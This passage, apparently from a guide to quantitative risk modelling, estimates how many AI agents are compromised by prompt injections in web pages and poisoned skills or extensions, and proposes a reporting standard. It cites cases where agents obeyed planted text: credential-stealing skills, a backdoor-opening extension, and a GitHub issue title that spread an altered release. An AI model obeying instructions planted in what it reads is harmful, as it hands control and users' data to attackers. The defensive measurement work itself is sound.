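| Agents mostly visit popular sites | 29 | 0.3 |
| One visit in a million goes to a promoted malicious page | 180 | 22 |
| The search missed 90% of serious injections and 10% of others | 193 | 18 |
| Half the agents have safeguards that cut success tenfold | 88 | 1.0 |
| Skilled attackers write the serious injections | 202 | 44 |
| Serious injections grow 32% a quarter for a year | 164 | 5.3 |

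The second row uses the density of 1.45 per million from the earlier example of weighting pages by visits. The third row is for a case where thieves push a few pages up the search results. This adds only 1,000 encounters, which raises total compromises by an eighth but serious compromises twelvefold.

Correcting for missed injections also raises the serious count far more than the total.

Tests of individual safeguards have found that they reduce attack success by anywhere from threefold to fortyfold. A tenfold reduction on half of the agents would lower the estimate from 160 compromises to 88, because the agents without safeguards would still account for 80. Even perfect safeguards on the protected half would prevent only 8 more, so the share of agents with safeguards matters more here than how strong the safeguards are.

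No published test gives a skilled attacker's success rate against agents in everyday use. The table uses an assumed rate of 50%, roughly the rate at which successful contest attacks worked again on the same models, and applies it only to the 88 encounters with serious injections. Applying it to all 8,000 encounters would give 4,000 compromises, but a attacker that skilled has little reason to write injections that ask for random numbers.

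The last row assumes that the growth Google found in malicious injections continues, which would about triple them in a year. But the number of malicious items can rise while their share of all items falls. The email company Paubox relays figures from a scan of agent skills in which the number of malicious skills rose from around 600 to more than 3,000 between March and May 2026, while the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

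Across the table, total compromises vary by a factor of 7, and serious compromises by a factor of about 140. Most compromises are pranks or attempts to deter scrapers, so the total stays fairly stable whatever serious attackers do. An analyst worried about theft should estimate it separately, because even a well-measured total gives very little information about it.

Some inputs can't be changed independently. Leaving out injections in HTTP headers lowers the density to about 5.6 injections per million pages. But multiplying that by the 3.9% success rate for plain text would discount for headers twice, because that rate already includes runs with header injections as failures.

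### One poisoned add-on

Estimating an average rate per page works reasonably well when many small sources contribute to the total, but with add-ons, one source can outweigh all the others.

Zenity (2026), which sells security for agents, reports that one malicious skill had more than 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months. A hypothetical registry of 100,000 skills would have 160 malicious ones if it matched the 0.16% share that Liu and colleagues measured. If each had 280 installs, the average in the ClawHavoc campaign, they would have about 45,000 in total. Adding the skill Zenity reported would raise the malicious share of listings from 0.160% to 0.161%, but it would increase malicious installs more than sixfold.

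If one install in five is a separate deployment in use, and half of those carry out the malicious instructions, the installs lead to 25,000 compromises. All of them would be serious if the skill stole credentials. At 1.8 serious compromises per billion web pages, agents would have to fetch about 14 trillion pages to suffer as many, which is what 700 million agents would fetch in a year.

Both assumptions could easily be wrong, because download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a family of skills from the same research with over 1.7 million installs, but this figure counts total downloads, not unique victims. The skills were harmless until the attackers added malicious instructions, so an early install led to a compromise only if that copy later picked up the change. The Eclipse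 Foundation, which operates a registry of code-editor extensions, says in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that a reported 35,800 downloads of malware overstated the number of affected users. Bots had inflated the count, as had the attackers, who wanted to make their extensions more visible.

A short exposure can also reach many people. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone published a malicious version of an extension for Anthropic's coding agent on the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October. The news site BleepingComputer put the number of exposed developers at up to 5,000, but Cursor gave no number. The extension tried to open a backdoor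 and may not have succeeded every time, so the number of exposed developers is an upper limit on how many machines it took over.

Another problem is that the formula can undercount losses from attacks that spread, such as the Cline attack. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) traces about 4,000 downloads of an altered release to one instruction that one agent obeyed. The formula counts this as a single compromise, and $h$, the probability that a compromise causes a loss, cannot exceed 1. For attacks that spread, the analyst should replace $h$ with the average number of losses per compromise, which can be in the thousands. The Cline attack caused fewer losses than the title suggests, because the release only added what GitLab's Advisory Database calls an unrelated, non-malicious package.

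Large events also tend to share a cause. In *MalSkillBench*, 607 of the 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub used the same trick, a harmless-looking task that first requires the user or agent to install a fake dependency. A single new detection rule might stop most such skills, or attackers might find a new trick that gets past every registry at once.

If an add-on that compromises 25,000 deployments appears once every five years on average, the long-run rate is 5,000 compromised deployments a year, but the chance of at least one such add-on appearing in a given year is only about 18%. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, very large losses separately, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount rather than the expected harm.

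### Combining uncertain inputs

The estimate can change much more when several inputs are wrong together than when only one is. If the search missed 90% of serious injections, their number then tripled, and skilled attackers wrote them all, there would be about 1,300 serious compromises per billion pages, about 750 times the starting estimate. Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, though, because independent inputs are rarely all wrong in the same direction.

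A log-normal distribution suits inputs that could be ten times too low as easily as ten times too high. The logarithm of such an input follows a bell curve. Let "uncertain by a factor of $k$" mean that there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between the median divided by $k$ and the median times $k$. If the inputs are independent, the squares of the logarithms add up, so the product is uncertain by a factor $K$, where

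$$\ln K = \sqrt{(\ln k_1)^2 + (\ln k_2)^2 + (\ln k_3)^2}$$

For the 50,000 agents, say that the density on the pages they visit is uncertain by a factor of 10, the success rate by a factor of 5 and the number of pages they fetch by a factor of 3. Then

$$\ln K = \sqrt{2.30^2 + 1.61^2 + 1.10^2} = 3.02, \qquad K \approx 20$$

Multiplying the three factors would have given 150. With a median of 160 compromises, the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 3,200.

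This distribution is so skewed that "the estimate" could mean several very different numbers. The median is 160, but a few very high possibilities pull the mean up to about 520. An analyst who needs the expected number of compromises should use the mean. The single most likely value is only about 15. This matters when the inputs come from experts, who tend to report the value they think most likely, as Murray and colleagues note. In their ransomware study, the mean of the experts' combined distribution lay above the middle half of the results, as it does here.

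The inputs may also be correlated. If attackers concentrate on agents that are easy to hijack, a high density will tend to go with a high success rate. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of density and success rate, $K$ rises from 20 to 36 and the mean from 520 to about 850. If developers instead best protect the agents that face the most attacks, the correlation is negative, and at −0.5 $K$ falls to about 10.

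The formula for $K$ works only for log-normal inputs that are multiplied together. For anything more complicated, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the number of compromises, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. Dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results gives the 95% interval. A simulation can add up several channels, include a rare add-on attack in some of the draws, and use a different distribution for each input. Murray and colleagues, for example, use beta distributions for probabilities because values drawn from them cannot exceed 100%.

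Simulations handle correlated inputs by drawing them together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas as one tool for this, which describe how inputs move together separately from the range of each one. Murray and colleagues use a simpler method for expert estimates and take all the inputs in a draw from the same expert. If one expert expects 1 injection per million pages and a success rate of 1%, and another expects 100 per million and 10%, their estimates are 10 and 10,000 compromises per billion pages. If the simulation mixed their answers, half the draws would combine one expert's injection density with the other's success rate and give 100 or 1,000, which are both more moderate than either expert's estimate.

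### Finding the input most worth measuring

With independent log-normal inputs, each input's share of the uncertainty is its squared logarithm divided by the total. In the example, density accounts for 58%, the success rate for 28% and the number of pages for 13%. The effect of better data is easy to calculate:

| Improvement | Uncertainty of the result |
|---|---|
| None | Factor of 20 |
| Number of pages known exactly | Factor of 17 |
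| Success rate known exactly | Factor of 13 |
| Density known to within a factor of 2 | Factor of 8 |

A rough measurement of density on the pages that agents visit would therefore improve this estimate more than another security test, however good. A developer with fetch logs could probably make that measurement with little effort, while an outsider might find it easier to improve the estimate of the success rate.

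In their simulations, Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total risk changes once one factor is known. All four factors, from the number of attackers to the damage, had about the same effect. When factors matter about equally, measuring any one of them would not narrow the estimate much.

Splitting an input into parts sometimes makes it easier to measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper that explains the method, advises against splitting when data on the combined result already exist. If a developer can count how often its agents obey planted text, it gains little by separately estimating how often they read the text, believe it and get past a filter. Experts estimating these steps may also each imagine a different attack, in which case their combined numbers don't describe any single attack.

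Bayesian methods combine new data with the earlier estimate, weighting each by its precision. If the earlier density is 8 per million, uncertain by a factor of 10, and a new study of visited pages finds 1 per million, uncertain by a factor of 3, the combined estimate is about 1.5 per million, uncertain by a factor of 2.7. The median estimate of compromises then falls from 160 to about 29, and its uncertainty falls from a factor of 20 to a factor of 9.

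Inputs that nobody can measure need review by someone else. In one check of the method, the developers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert. Murray and colleagues also warn that reviewers who see a finished model may shift their estimates towards its numbers, so it is safer to ask for their estimates before showing them the model.

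### What the interval leaves out

A larger crawl, more test pages and logs of what agents fetch would narrow the interval of 8 to 3,200. But the interval covers only errors in the three inputs, and more of this data would not fix the following problems.

The estimate covers only the web, and attacks through other channels would add to the total. If each of the 50,000 agents also reads 5,000 emails a year, they read 250 million in total. At the same success rate, email would cause as many compromises as the web if about one in 31,000 emails carried an attack. No published figure shows whether the true share is higher or lower.

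Attackers also change their methods, so an interval based on data from October 2025 covers only that month's attacks. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Murray and colleagues expect their models of cybercrime to need constant updating and eventual replacement, and say that entirely new kinds of attack would require a different approach. An analyst can describe a few such attacks as separate scenarios, but a wider interval wouldn't account for them.

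Agents change too, sometimes suddenly when a developer replaces the underlying model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that results from attacking a particular model quickly become obsolete. Every estimate should therefore name the models it covers and be retired once most deployments use other models.

Finally, the definition of success can affect the estimate more than all the measurement error. Counting every obeyed instruction gives 160 compromises, while counting only those that seek commands or data gives 1.8, about ninety times fewer. Because the definition is chosen rather than uncertain, the two results should appear separately, each with its own interval.

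### A short reporting standard

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. That works only if readers can tell what the numbers describe. Eight items are enough for most estimates:

| Item | In the web example |
|---|---|
| Population | 50,000 agents that browse the public web |
| Period | One year, at the attack density of October 2025 |
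| Unit | Compromises, with each encounter counted separately |
| Attack mix | Injections that a phrase search can find, about 1% of which seek commands or data |
| Safeguards | None beyond the models' own resistance |
| Sources | Khodayari and colleagues for density and the range of success rates; assumptions for pages fetched, the 2% success rate and all three uncertainty factors |
| Interval | Median 160, mean about 520, 95% interval 8 to 3,200 |
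| Known omissions | Email, documents, code and add-ons; pages that show injections only to agents; newer attacks and models |

An estimate that includes add-ons should also state what size of event counts as very large and the probability of at least one such event during the period. Otherwise readers can't tell whether an expected 5,000 compromises a year means about 5,000 every year or 25,000 in one year out of five.
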